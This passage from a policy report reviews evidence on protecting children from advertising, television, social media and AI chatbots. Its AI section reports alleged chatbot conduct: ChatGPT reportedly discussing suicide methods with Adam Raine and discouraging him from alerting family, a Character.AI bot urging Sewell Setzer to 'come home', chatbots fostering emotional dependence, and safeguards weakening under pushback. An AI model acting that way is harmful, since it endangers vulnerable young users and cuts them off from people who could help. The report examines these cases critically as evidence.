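By 1981 the proceeding was also no longer politically viable. On 1 March 1978, before the formal proposal appeared, the Washington Post wrote in an editorial that the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". The agency's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had assumed that few members of Congress would side with sellers of junk food against families. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) recalls that the editorial took this advantage away, because opponents could now say they were defending parents from the government.

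The industries raised $16 million to fight the proposals, a quarter of the FTC's budget. Cereal, sugar, sweet and toy makers joined in, as did broadcasters and wheat farmers. Cigarette companies did not advertise to children, but they helped because they expected to be the next target. Congress let the agency's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, which briefly shut it down, and then passed a law forbidding it to use unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising. Ronald Reagan, elected that November, appointed a new chairman who opposed the whole effort.

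People who worked at the agency disagree about the lesson. Beales, who later ran its consumer-protection bureau, blames the proposal for overreaching and trying to do the job of parents. Pertschuk admits to political mistakes but sees the outcome as a victory for business lobbying. In an interview with The Capitol Forum, Luke Herrine disputes the usual history, which he says relies heavily on Beales. Westen says the agency stopped mainly for political reasons, though the practical problems were real. He regrets putting every remedy into one proceeding, which united all the opponents. The audience figures suggest the first proposal would have been in trouble even with a friendly Congress.

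### Quebec and Sweden

In 1980, while the FTC was losing this fight, Quebec banned commercial advertising directed at children under 13, and Canada's Supreme Court later upheld the ban. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, the question that had defeated Westen's team, officials in Quebec must consider the nature of the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. This test gives advertisers less certainty than a fixed audience percentage, but it can cover a toy commercial shown during a programme that the whole family watches.

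Global News' *Ad bans lead to less fast food eating in Quebec, study says* describes the best-known attempt to measure the effect of Quebec's ban. The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis used household spending records from 1984 to 1992. They expected the ban to matter most to French-speaking families with children in Quebec, because English-speaking children there could still see commercials on channels from Ontario and the United States. They therefore compared these families with similar ones in Ontario, and also compared language groups and households with and without children. The ban appeared to make affected families 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week, and to cut spending on it by about $88 million a year.

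The study's main weakness is that its records begin four years after the ban, so it has no before-and-after comparison. If French-speaking parents in Quebec already bought less fast food for their children, for reasons that did not apply to their childless neighbours, that difference would look like an effect of the ban. The three-way comparison still rules out many simpler explanations, and the result is at least moderate evidence that commercials aimed at children change what families buy. The FTC's staff had found little evidence of this kind when they looked in 1981, 30 years before Dhar and Baylis published their study.

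Sweden bans television advertising aimed at children under 12, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Sweden could not apply the ban to channels broadcasting from other EU countries. The ban therefore did not cover TV3, a popular Swedish-language channel that broadcast from London. Quebec's language barrier probably made its ban more effective than Sweden's, and certainly made the effect easier to measure.

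### What Congress did instead

The United States settled for milder rules. The Children's Television Act of 1990 limited commercials in children's programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays, as CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids and of trying to stymie it* (2017) recounts. The limits reduced the number of commercials a four-year-old saw but did not help the child understand them.

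The act also required stations to serve children's educational needs, but did not specify how much programming that took. Some stations listed cartoons such as *The Jetsons* as educational. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, set a guideline of three hours a week of programmes designed to teach. A station that met it could expect routine approval of that part of its licence renewal. Stations could easily count the hours, but nobody had to show that children learned anything from the programmes. The FCC loosened the rule in 2019, when many children had already moved to cable and streaming services, which the rule did not cover.

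Another law of 1996 required new television sets to include the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by their rating for violence, sex or language. Because the law left the decision to each family, it did not depend on proof that these programmes harmed children. By 2000 manufacturers were putting the V-chip in all new sets except the smallest. But in a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, only 15% of parents had ever used it, and many who owned a set with a V-chip did not know they had one. This is a poor precedent for relying on parental controls in chatbots, unless companies switch them on by default.

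### What later natural experiments found

For decades researchers had reported that children who watched a lot of television did worse at school. But parents decide how much their children watch, so these comparisons had the same flaw as the JED Foundation's survey of distressed pupils and AI. Gentzkow and Shapiro avoided this problem by using the order in which American cities got television.

The FCC stopped licensing new television stations in September 1948 because existing ones were interfering with one another, and did not resume until April 1952. Some cities therefore got television years later than others for reasons that had little to do with their children. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined the test scores of more than 300,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12 in 1965, adjusting for cities' population and income because larger and richer cities tended to get television first. In a city that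 got television in 1954, the sixth-graders had grown up with it from infancy, while the twelfth-graders had been about six when it arrived. If early viewing damaged children's minds, sixth-graders in such a city should have scored lower, relative to twelfth-graders, than sixth-graders in cities where both grades had grown up with television.

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that each additional year of television before school raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. They could rule out a harm larger than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. The effects on reading and general knowledge were most positive for children whose families spoke another language at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the effect depends on what television replaces. A child whose parents would otherwise have spent the afternoon reading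 aloud may have gained nothing or lost a little.

The study is only partly reassuring, even with so many pupils. Its best estimate suggests a benefit, but it could not exclude a harm of 0.03 standard deviations a year, which would add up to 0.15 over five years and matter across a whole population. It also measured 1950s programmes, and did not test the effects of violence or of viewing by older children. It appeared about 55 years after the first congressional hearing.

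Educators designed *Sesame Street*, which began in November 1969, to prepare poor children for school. The Educational Testing Service, a nonprofit that develops exams, tried to evaluate the programme by encouraging a random selection of families to watch. The first trial failed because too many of the other families watched as well. The researchers then chose Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and Los Angeles, where many low-income homes could not receive the programme, and gave a random selection of those homes cable television or a converter. Children in the selected homes gained 0.36 standard deviations more than the others on a vocabulary test, or about an extra year of learning. But the researchers also encouraged these families to watch, and critics argued that the encouragement itself may have made parents pay more attention to learning.

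*Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) looked for lasting effects of *Sesame Street* across the United States. About a third of Americans lived where they could not receive the programme. Many of the stations that carried it broadcast on UHF, which had a shorter range and which only 54% of homes with a television could pick up. The study used census records to compare areas with good and bad reception, and children who were six or under in 1969 with those already too old to benefit. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney says that better reception made children 16% less likely to fall behind the normal grade for their age. An earlier version of the study, *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2015), found larger gains for boys, Black children and children in poor areas. The estimates for adult education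 and earnings were too imprecise to show whether the benefit lasted.

### What a blanket ban would have cost

Congress could have responded to the 1952 hearing by keeping television away from children under six until someone had shown it to be safe. On Gentzkow and Shapiro's best estimate, a child who missed five years of viewing as a result would have scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower on tests as a teenager. Children with the least help at home would have lost the most, and they would also have missed *Sesame Street*. Researchers might never have shown that television was safe, because both natural experiments needed places where young children were already watching.

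The ban would have had benefits. The children in the Canadian town without television slept and played more, which supports the early worry that television would crowd out other activities. The ban might also have made some aggressive children less aggressive, but neither natural experiment tested this, and the number of such children is as uncertain as it was in 1972. Neither study supports the fear that television would stunt young children's minds. The concern about advertising has held up better. The FTC's staff confirmed that young children do not understand advertising, and Quebec's experience suggests that it affects what families buy.

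Children would have lost much less from restrictions on commercials than from restrictions on viewing. Of the 192 stations that showed *Sesame Street*, 176 belonged to the public network, which did not depend on advertising. Commercial programmes were at greater risk, and the networks asked Westen's team why they should make shows for young children if they could not sell advertising during them. Westen answered that Congress could require broadcasters to carry such programmes in return for their free use of the public airwaves, or pay for more of them on public television.

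## Social media from the age-13 rule to bans for under-16s

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the first US federal law on children's online privacy, grew out of the same worry as the fight over cereal commercials, that companies were taking advantage of children too young to understand marketing. In 1998 the FTC surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89% collected personal information from children and fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. Congress passed COPPA that October. It requires a company that runs a website for children, or knows that a particular user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information.

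The age of 13 was a political compromise. The Wall Street Journal's *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (2019) recounts that Ed Markey, the congressman behind the law, first wanted it to cover children up to 16. Online businesses objected, as did civil-liberties groups, which feared that teenagers would need a parent's permission to look up contraception or abuse. Markey later said he had known that 13 was too young. Congress made no finding about mental health, and could hardly have made one about social media, because Facebook launched six years later.

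COPPA allows a ten-year-old to join a social network, but collecting parents' consent is expensive, so most companies barred children under 13 and asked new users for a date of birth. Because the duty to get consent depended on whether a company actually knew a user was under 13, companies had a reason not to check the answers. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, more than half of the parents of American twelve-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and most of those parents had helped to open it.

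For two decades, federal law required little of social media companies beyond getting parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. A company could give a 13-year-old the same feed and notifications as an adult without studying how they affected teenagers. Even the largest penalties concerned data. In 2019 YouTube agreed to pay $170 million over collecting children's information without their parents' consent, in a case that did not address how the videos affected them.

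### The dispute over correlations

Depression among American teenagers rose after about 2010, as smartphones spread, and in 2018 the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues linked the two trends. The best-known challenge to that link is Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), which used surveys of 355,358 American and British adolescents. Because researchers can define "technology use" and "well-being" in many reasonable ways, Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of versions of the analysis and compared the results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Wearing glasses had a stronger negative association with well-being, and eating potatoes had one nearly as strong.

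In *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020), Twenge, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues objected that the analysis combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. It also controlled for some things that social media might affect, such as how a child gets on with parents, which could hide part of the harm. When Twenge, Haidt and others reran the analysis in 2022 for girls and social media alone, they found associations between 0.11 and 0.24. The upper end is slightly larger than most correlations between television violence and aggression that divided the Surgeon General's committee in 1972.

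The reply seems right that an average over all screens is of little use to someone regulating Instagram. Focusing on the group with the strongest link can exaggerate that link, but the pattern for girls has appeared in several datasets. The larger problem is that both sides analysed correlations. Unhappiness may lead girls to spend more time on Instagram, and analysing a different subgroup would not rule that out.

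Newer surveys have the same limitation. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, questioned 365 Australian children shortly before their country's ban. Those who had ever used social media, or had started younger, reported more anxiety and depression. Age at first use accounted for about 5% of the variation in anxiety, far more than Orben and Przybylski's figure, but anxiety may also lead children to start earlier. Having an account was less strongly related to anxiety than ever having used social media, and was not statistically significantly related to depression. This somewhat weakens the case for the law, which restricts accounts but not other use.

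### Experiments and the spread of Facebook

Economists have come closer to isolating cause and effect. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin treated this staggered launch as a natural experiment, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done with the arrival of television. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that did not yet have it.

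Gentzkow also worked on two experiments that paid people to deactivate their accounts. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran the first before the 2018 US elections and published it as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). A larger team ran the second before the 2020 election and published it as *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025).

| Study | Comparison | People | Result |
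|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues (2022) | Colleges with and without Facebook, 2004 to 2006 | American college students | Mental health 0.085 standard deviations worse with Facebook |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Four weeks off Facebook or normal use | About 1,700 American adults | Well-being 0.09 standard deviations better without it |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | Six weeks off or one week off | 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users | Emotional state 0.06 standard deviations better without Facebook, 0.04 without Instagram |

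These results agree fairly well and suggest a small average harm, but none of the three studies looked at children. The college study is also out of date for today's products, because the Facebook of 2004 was a website of profiles that students mostly opened on a computer. In the deactivation experiments, individuals left while their friends stayed online. A fourteen-year-old who leaves alone may miss party invitations, but may not if the whole class leaves too. The college study does not have this problem, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once.

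Smaller experiments have given mixed results, as expected if the true effect is this small. Detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations with 80% power requires about 4,400 people per group. A 2025 review by Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten experiments on giving up social media, with 4,674 participants in total, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. A single trial of that size would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. Another 2025 study, in JAMA Network Open, reported that young adults' depression symptoms fell by about a quarter during a week off social media, but it had no control group, and people who volunteer for a "detox" probably expect to feel better.

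A better test is under way in Bradford, England. The trial, which researchers including Orben announced in January 2026, involves about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 and limits some of them to an hour of social media a day. It assigns the limit by whole year group so that friends cut down together. A research review for the UK government recommends prioritising such experiments, along with natural experiments, if ministers want causal evidence within two or three years.

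The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the older evidence in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (December 2023). Their committee concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, but did not rule out serious harm to some of them. *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media* (Lim, Cheng and Lim, 2026), a review for clinicians, similarly finds that hours of use are a poor guide to risk, which seems to depend more on how vulnerable the child is and what they see. If this is right, the average effects in the table hide larger ones in a minority of teenagers.

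### From proof of harm to proof of safety

In May 2023, seven months before the National Academies reported, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy published an advisory called *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the advisory as finding too little evidence to determine whether social media was sufficiently safe for children and adolescents.

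The two documents are compatible. The National Academies would say that no one had proved that Instagram harms fourteen-year-olds in general, and Murthy would say that Meta, its owner, had not proved the app safe for them. On this evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Murthy wanted companies to carry that burden, and compared social media with medicines and toys, which have to meet safety standards. He argued that children could not wait years for researchers to learn the full extent of the effects.

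The advisory had no legal force, and it set no standard for what would count as sufficiently safe. No study can exclude every harm. A trial with a few thousand teenagers in each group could exclude an average effect of more than about 0.1 standard deviations, but someone would still have to decide whether that was safe enough. The advisory cited a finding that adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health, which is another correlation. In 2024 Murthy asked Congress to require a warning label. A label would leave the product available to the same children, which is a much milder remedy than the change in the burden of proof might suggest.

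### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has gone much further, requiring ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" since 10 December 2025 to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), but children and parents face no penalty. Even if the law worked perfectly, a fourteen-year-old could still watch YouTube without an account (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*).

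The government's case rested partly on what children encounter online. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, cites a government-commissioned study in which about 70% of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour. These findings are good reasons to want safer platforms, but they don't show that children would be better off waiting until 16. That depends on what children would do instead and how they would cope when they joined.

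The rule is precautionary about harm, because it applies even if nobody knows whether an app is harmful, and a platform cannot escape it by showing that its product is safe. It is less precautionary about compliance. *Early insights from eSafety's comprehensive evaluation project*, a statement from Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, explains that to win a fine the regulator must prove in court that a company failed to take reasonable steps, taking into account their cost and effectiveness. The regulator therefore loses if nobody can show what the company should have done about a particular child's account.

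Unlike California's toy ban, the Australian rule came with a plan to study it. The regulator, working with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 before the rule began and will follow them for two years. An independent review of the law must also begin within that time. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results, from 803 of the children, aged 10 to 15, whom the researchers questioned again in March and April 2026.

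| | Before the rule | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know that the child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account before the rule still had one afterwards. Around 13% of all the children gave up every restricted account they had, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only about 3% of all the children lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms.

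Few children needed elaborate workarounds to keep an account. Of those who still had one, half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% mentioned a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country.

Barnes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the medical journal BMJ. They followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms three months after the rule took effect. In their main test, they found no clear difference in use between children just under 16 and those just over 16. The two groups should be alike except that the rule covers only the younger one, so a sudden difference at 16 would probably have been due to the rule.

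However, Barnes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a very large effect, a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%. The study had a 40% to 75% chance of detecting more modest changes in the time children spent on social media. It is good evidence that the rule did not greatly change teenagers' habits, but it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16.

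Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a later study with similar results, published in JAMA Pediatrics in December 2026. Of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 surveyed in July, 57 had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a separate group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, but the study suggests that enforcement had not greatly improved by July.

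### Why Australia has not yet tested the theory of harm

How much a ban can help children by reducing their exposure to social media depends on how much that exposure falls. If having an account lowers a child's well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, a fall of about ten percentage points in account-holding would raise average well-being by only 0.01 standard deviations. A simple comparison of children with and without the rule would need around 150,000 children in each group to detect that. If well-being stays flat in Australia, that will therefore be very weak evidence about whether social media is harmful.

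The regulator recognises this and does not think the policy's intended outcomes can be tested yet, because platforms have not removed most of the accounts. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, as one would expect whether or not the theory of harm is true. Comparing children who lost their accounts with those who kept them would not solve the problem, because children who enter a false birth date or get their parents' help with the age check probably differ from other children in ways that also affect well-being.

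One argument for a national rule has better support. Haidt argues that parents give in because every other child is online, and that a common age limit would relieve this pressure. In the regulator's survey, the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with other families fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These declines are modest, and some people may have given the answers they thought the government wanted, but the declines occurred even though most children were still online.

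The early results also show how a weakly enforced rule could do harm. LifeLab, a health-education programme at the University of Southampton, warns that platforms may assume no young people are left and weaken the protections for them. A thirteen-year-old whose account gives her age as 17 may also miss protections meant for her real age. The growing share of parents who did not know about their child's use is also a concern, because a child who is not supposed to have an account may be slower to tell a parent about a frightening message.

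The main worry for the children who did lose access is isolation. *Social media bans* (2026), by the British suicide-prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, cites reports that distressed teenagers contacted an Australian helpline because they felt cut off from their support networks. Nobody knows how common this is, but it fits Sunstein's objection about the losses to expect when a government takes away something people already rely on.

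*Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the regulator found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, although they used messaging apps and online games more often. This only mildly eases the concern that the ban would lead teenagers to turn to chatbots, because so few children had left social media that there was little for a chatbot to replace.

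Better evidence should follow. Barnes and colleagues planned a second follow-up for December 2026, and Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, describe a study that will question young adolescents four times. But the rule may make it harder to recruit participants. Researchers often find teenagers through social media advertisements, and O'Dea, McKenzie and Torok (2026), in *How Australia's social media minimum age law may reshape research recruitment*, expect those aged 13 to 15 to become harder to reach. Recruiting through schools and parents instead takes longer and may miss children whose parents would not agree.

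How much these studies can show depends on enforcement. In June 2026 the Australian government said it would double the maximum penalty (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia toughens kids' social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*). By October the regulator was preparing a court case over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube but had not yet filed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*). Meta says it has removed more than 750,000 accounts, and it wants app stores or operating systems to check each user's age once for all services.

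Australia's High Court could still strike down the whole law. In November, it heard challenges from Reddit and a rights group, which argue that the law restricts political communication (*Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, ABC News, 2026).

### Other countries and California's law on addictive features

Other governments are pursuing restrictions before the Australian results are known. Barnes and colleagues report that the British government announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from serving children under 16, with restrictions that go beyond Australia's. France's National Assembly has passed an age limit of 15, with provisions for parental consent, and Denmark, Spain and Malaysia are among the countries considering similar laws. Indonesia and Brazil have already introduced restrictions. About a dozen American states have also passed restrictions,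 but federal courts have blocked most of them on free-speech grounds.

If these countries start at different times and enforce their rules with different success, researchers will have a much better natural experiment than Australia alone can provide, but they will need comparable surveys from before each rule begins. In *Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others*, a press release from BMJ Group, experts recommend measuring friendships, engagement at school and the platforms' own responses as well as screen time. They add that this need not delay action, but that is true only if somebody collects the first round of data before the rules begin.

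California has taken a different route with AB 1709, which Governor Newsom signed along with the two chatbot laws (LAist, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). AB 1709 deals with social media that lawmakers consider addictive. The design features at issue include autoplay and infinite scroll, which keep new videos or posts coming without the user choosing to see more. A company can respond to a law about features by redesigning its product, but an Australian fifteen-year-old cannot have a TikTok account however TikTok changes its feed. In a LifeLab survey, 81% of respondents supported limits on features and 46% supported a minimum age for signing up.

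A law can address a loss of self-control without calling it a disease, so it does not need the word "addictive". ITIF objects to that word for chatbots, and most teenagers who scroll for too long do not have a clinical disorder. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some American adults to use their phones less and let others set limits on their own future use. From the responses, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This is fairly strong evidence that people scroll more than they want to, though the study did not test particular features or include children.

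Two other objections apply to both age limits and feature limits. A platform cannot treat teenagers differently unless it knows which users are teenagers, so adults may have to prove their age too. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that many critics of bans accept that social media can be harmful, but worry about the side effects of age checks or about its role in how young people communicate and find information. Free-speech lawyers can also argue that a feed's design is part of how a platform presents speech, in which case a state needs a strong justification for regulating it.

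The evidence needed for that justification would be easier to collect for a feature than for a whole platform. A company could switch off autoplay for a random half of its fifteen-year-old users and learn within weeks whether they slept more. With hundreds of thousands of users in each half, it could detect far smaller effects than university studies can. But COPPA has never required such a test, and Australia's rule doesn't either.

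## What studies show so far about AI products and children

AI companies could run the same kind of test on a chatbot, for example by switching off its memory for a random half of its fifteen-year-old users, but none seems to have published such a test. The available evidence consists of case reports, incident collections, tests in which adults or software pose as children, teenagers' own accounts, and experiments that mostly enrolled adults. The best trials with children concern tutoring, a use that few people want to ban.

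### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after talking for months to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users create characters and chat with them. His chatbot played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In one of the exchanges that the New York Times published, the chatbot told him not to hurt himself, but in the last one it asked him to come home to it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that months of conversation can end in harm without any single message breaking a safety rule, so a filter that checks one reply at a time can miss such a case.

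The public knows more about Adam Raine, who was 16, but mostly from his parents' lawyers. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* recounts that he began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, confided in it about loneliness and anxiety late that autumn, and died on 11 April 2025. By April, according to the complaint, he was having more than 300 chats a day with it, up from a few dozen in January. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT also discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in. According to counts from the chat logs in Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages.

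OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teen's death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that, in its court filing, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. It filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either account. Both may be accurate but incomplete. A reply that gives the number of a crisis line also mentions suicide, so the count of 1,275 mentions may include referrals as well as encouragement.

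The complaint also argues from timing. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use of the chatbot then rose steeply. The new instructions may have led him to use it more, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have done so under the old instructions too.

It is hard to infer a cause from such cases because so many distressed young people now use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental-health advice from one, which The Washington Times (2026) puts at about 8.2 million people. If their suicide rate were 10 per 100,000 a year, about 820 of them would die each year even if chatbots had no effect. The real number would probably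 be higher, since people who seek such advice are more distressed than average. Lawyers will therefore keep finding chatbot conversations before young people's deaths, as Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, did in an October 2026 lawsuit over a 15-year-old. The content of those conversations is much better evidence of a cause than the fact that a teenager used a chatbot.

The Raine records support the narrower conclusion that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages and the conversations continued. A regulator doesn't need to know whether this changed the outcome for Adam before requiring companies to hand users in crisis over to a human, because a handover has very little effect on other users.

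### Reported incidents

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed a person under 18 or plausibly could have. Most came from an OECD incident monitor. The collection also covers many AI systems other than chatbots. In one incident, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

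A third of the incidents (447) involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation of children. For example, pupils in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so parental controls on their own phones would not have helped them. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, including 79 of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. In 146 incidents the main failure was overreliance or a misleadingly human design, the category closest to concerns about companion chatbots.

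Jiao and colleagues attributed 15% of the incidents mainly to a fault in the model, and 59% to how somebody deployed or governed it. They conclude that benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's answers, cannot by themselves anticipate most reported harms to children. Despite their title, they did not look up benchmark scores for any of the products involved, so the conclusion depends on how they sorted the incidents. For example, they counted it as a product in the wrong setting, not a model fault, when Snapchat's My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A benchmark that gave the user's age as 13 might well have caught that problem. Their two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and Jiao and colleagues treat the findings on failure type as provisional.

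The collection cannot be used to estimate how common any harm is, because nobody knows how many children used the same products without incident. It also misses slow harms, because a child who gradually stops phoning friends does not make the news. The steep rise in incidents after 2022 could reflect more harm, more use or more journalists looking for incidents.

### Tests with simulated children

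Testers can learn how a product responds to a child in danger without endangering one. The largest such test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a simulated teenager. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about subjects such as self-harm, medication and attachment to the chatbot. One language model played the teenager, adapting to each reply, and another graded the conversation against 22 safety criteria. Each chatbot went through the scenarios with and without an instruction that gave the user's age and asked it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

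| Criterion | Failures without the instruction | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction made chatbots much less likely to behave like a best friend, but it did not reduce the failures most likely to lead to a death. A company that knows a user's age therefore needs to do more than tell the model. Without the instruction, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager argued with a refusal. Real teenagers also argue with refusals, so a test that stops at the first answer will make a chatbot look safer than it is.

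Even so, 43.3% is not the share of teenagers' chats that go wrong, because the clinicians wrote the scenarios to be difficult and a chatbot could fail a criterion by asking a question too late. Mock and colleagues also tested the models through the interface that software developers use, which leaves out any crisis filters or parental controls that a company adds to its own app.

Earlier tests gave similarly poor results. Education Week (2025) reported one in which testers posing as teenagers in crisis got harmful advice about half the time. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a brief from the Toronto children's hospital SickKids, cites another in which four in ten therapy chatbots endorsed at least half of the harmful ideas that testers proposed. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a third in which companion chatbots responded badly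 to nearly 80% of simulated teenage crises. Its review of 100 studies found that researchers had proposed many safeguards but built few and evaluated even fewer. Some of those evaluations measured how well a filter performed but not whether it protected anyone.

Tests of AI toys have been much smaller. The best known, by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund in November 2025, covered a handful of toys and drew attention to Kumma, a talking bear made by FoloToy. Kumma gave the kind of answers about sex, matches and knives that worried California's legislators, and its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer. FoloToy withdrew the bear, then soon put it back on sale after a safety review. The test is strong evidence about the bear the testers bought, but it may not apply to the version on sale now. There seems to be no published trial of how months of play with such a toy affect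 a young child's speech or friendships.

### Teenagers' own accounts

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots. Users said the chatbots comforted them, let them explore who they were and gave them practice for real relationships. They also described neglecting schoolwork and replacing friends with chatbots. Some felt guilt or grief over a companion even though they knew it was artificial, which suggests that reminding users they are talking to an AI may help less than legislators hope. People who post about a problem are not typical users, so the posts cannot show how many teenagers become dependent on chatbots.

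*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 who used chatbots said it was like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions. ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a resulting worry that the researchers call relational displacement. A teenager who takes every awkward conversation to a chatbot may get less practice at having one with a parent or a friend.

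*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. This finding is consistent with the worry that AI companions displace human contact, but it could also reflect people with fewer friends turning to companions.

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes an experiment that presented adolescents and their parents with two styles of chatbot, one that talked like a caring friend and one that was open about being a machine. More adolescents preferred the friendlike one, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the others. This makes it more plausible that troubled teenagers are drawn to companion chatbots, in which case they would be over-represented among the users even if the chatbots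 did them no harm. It is also a reason for caution, because a harmful chatbot would mostly reach the teenagers least able to cope with it.

### Experiments on loneliness and flattery

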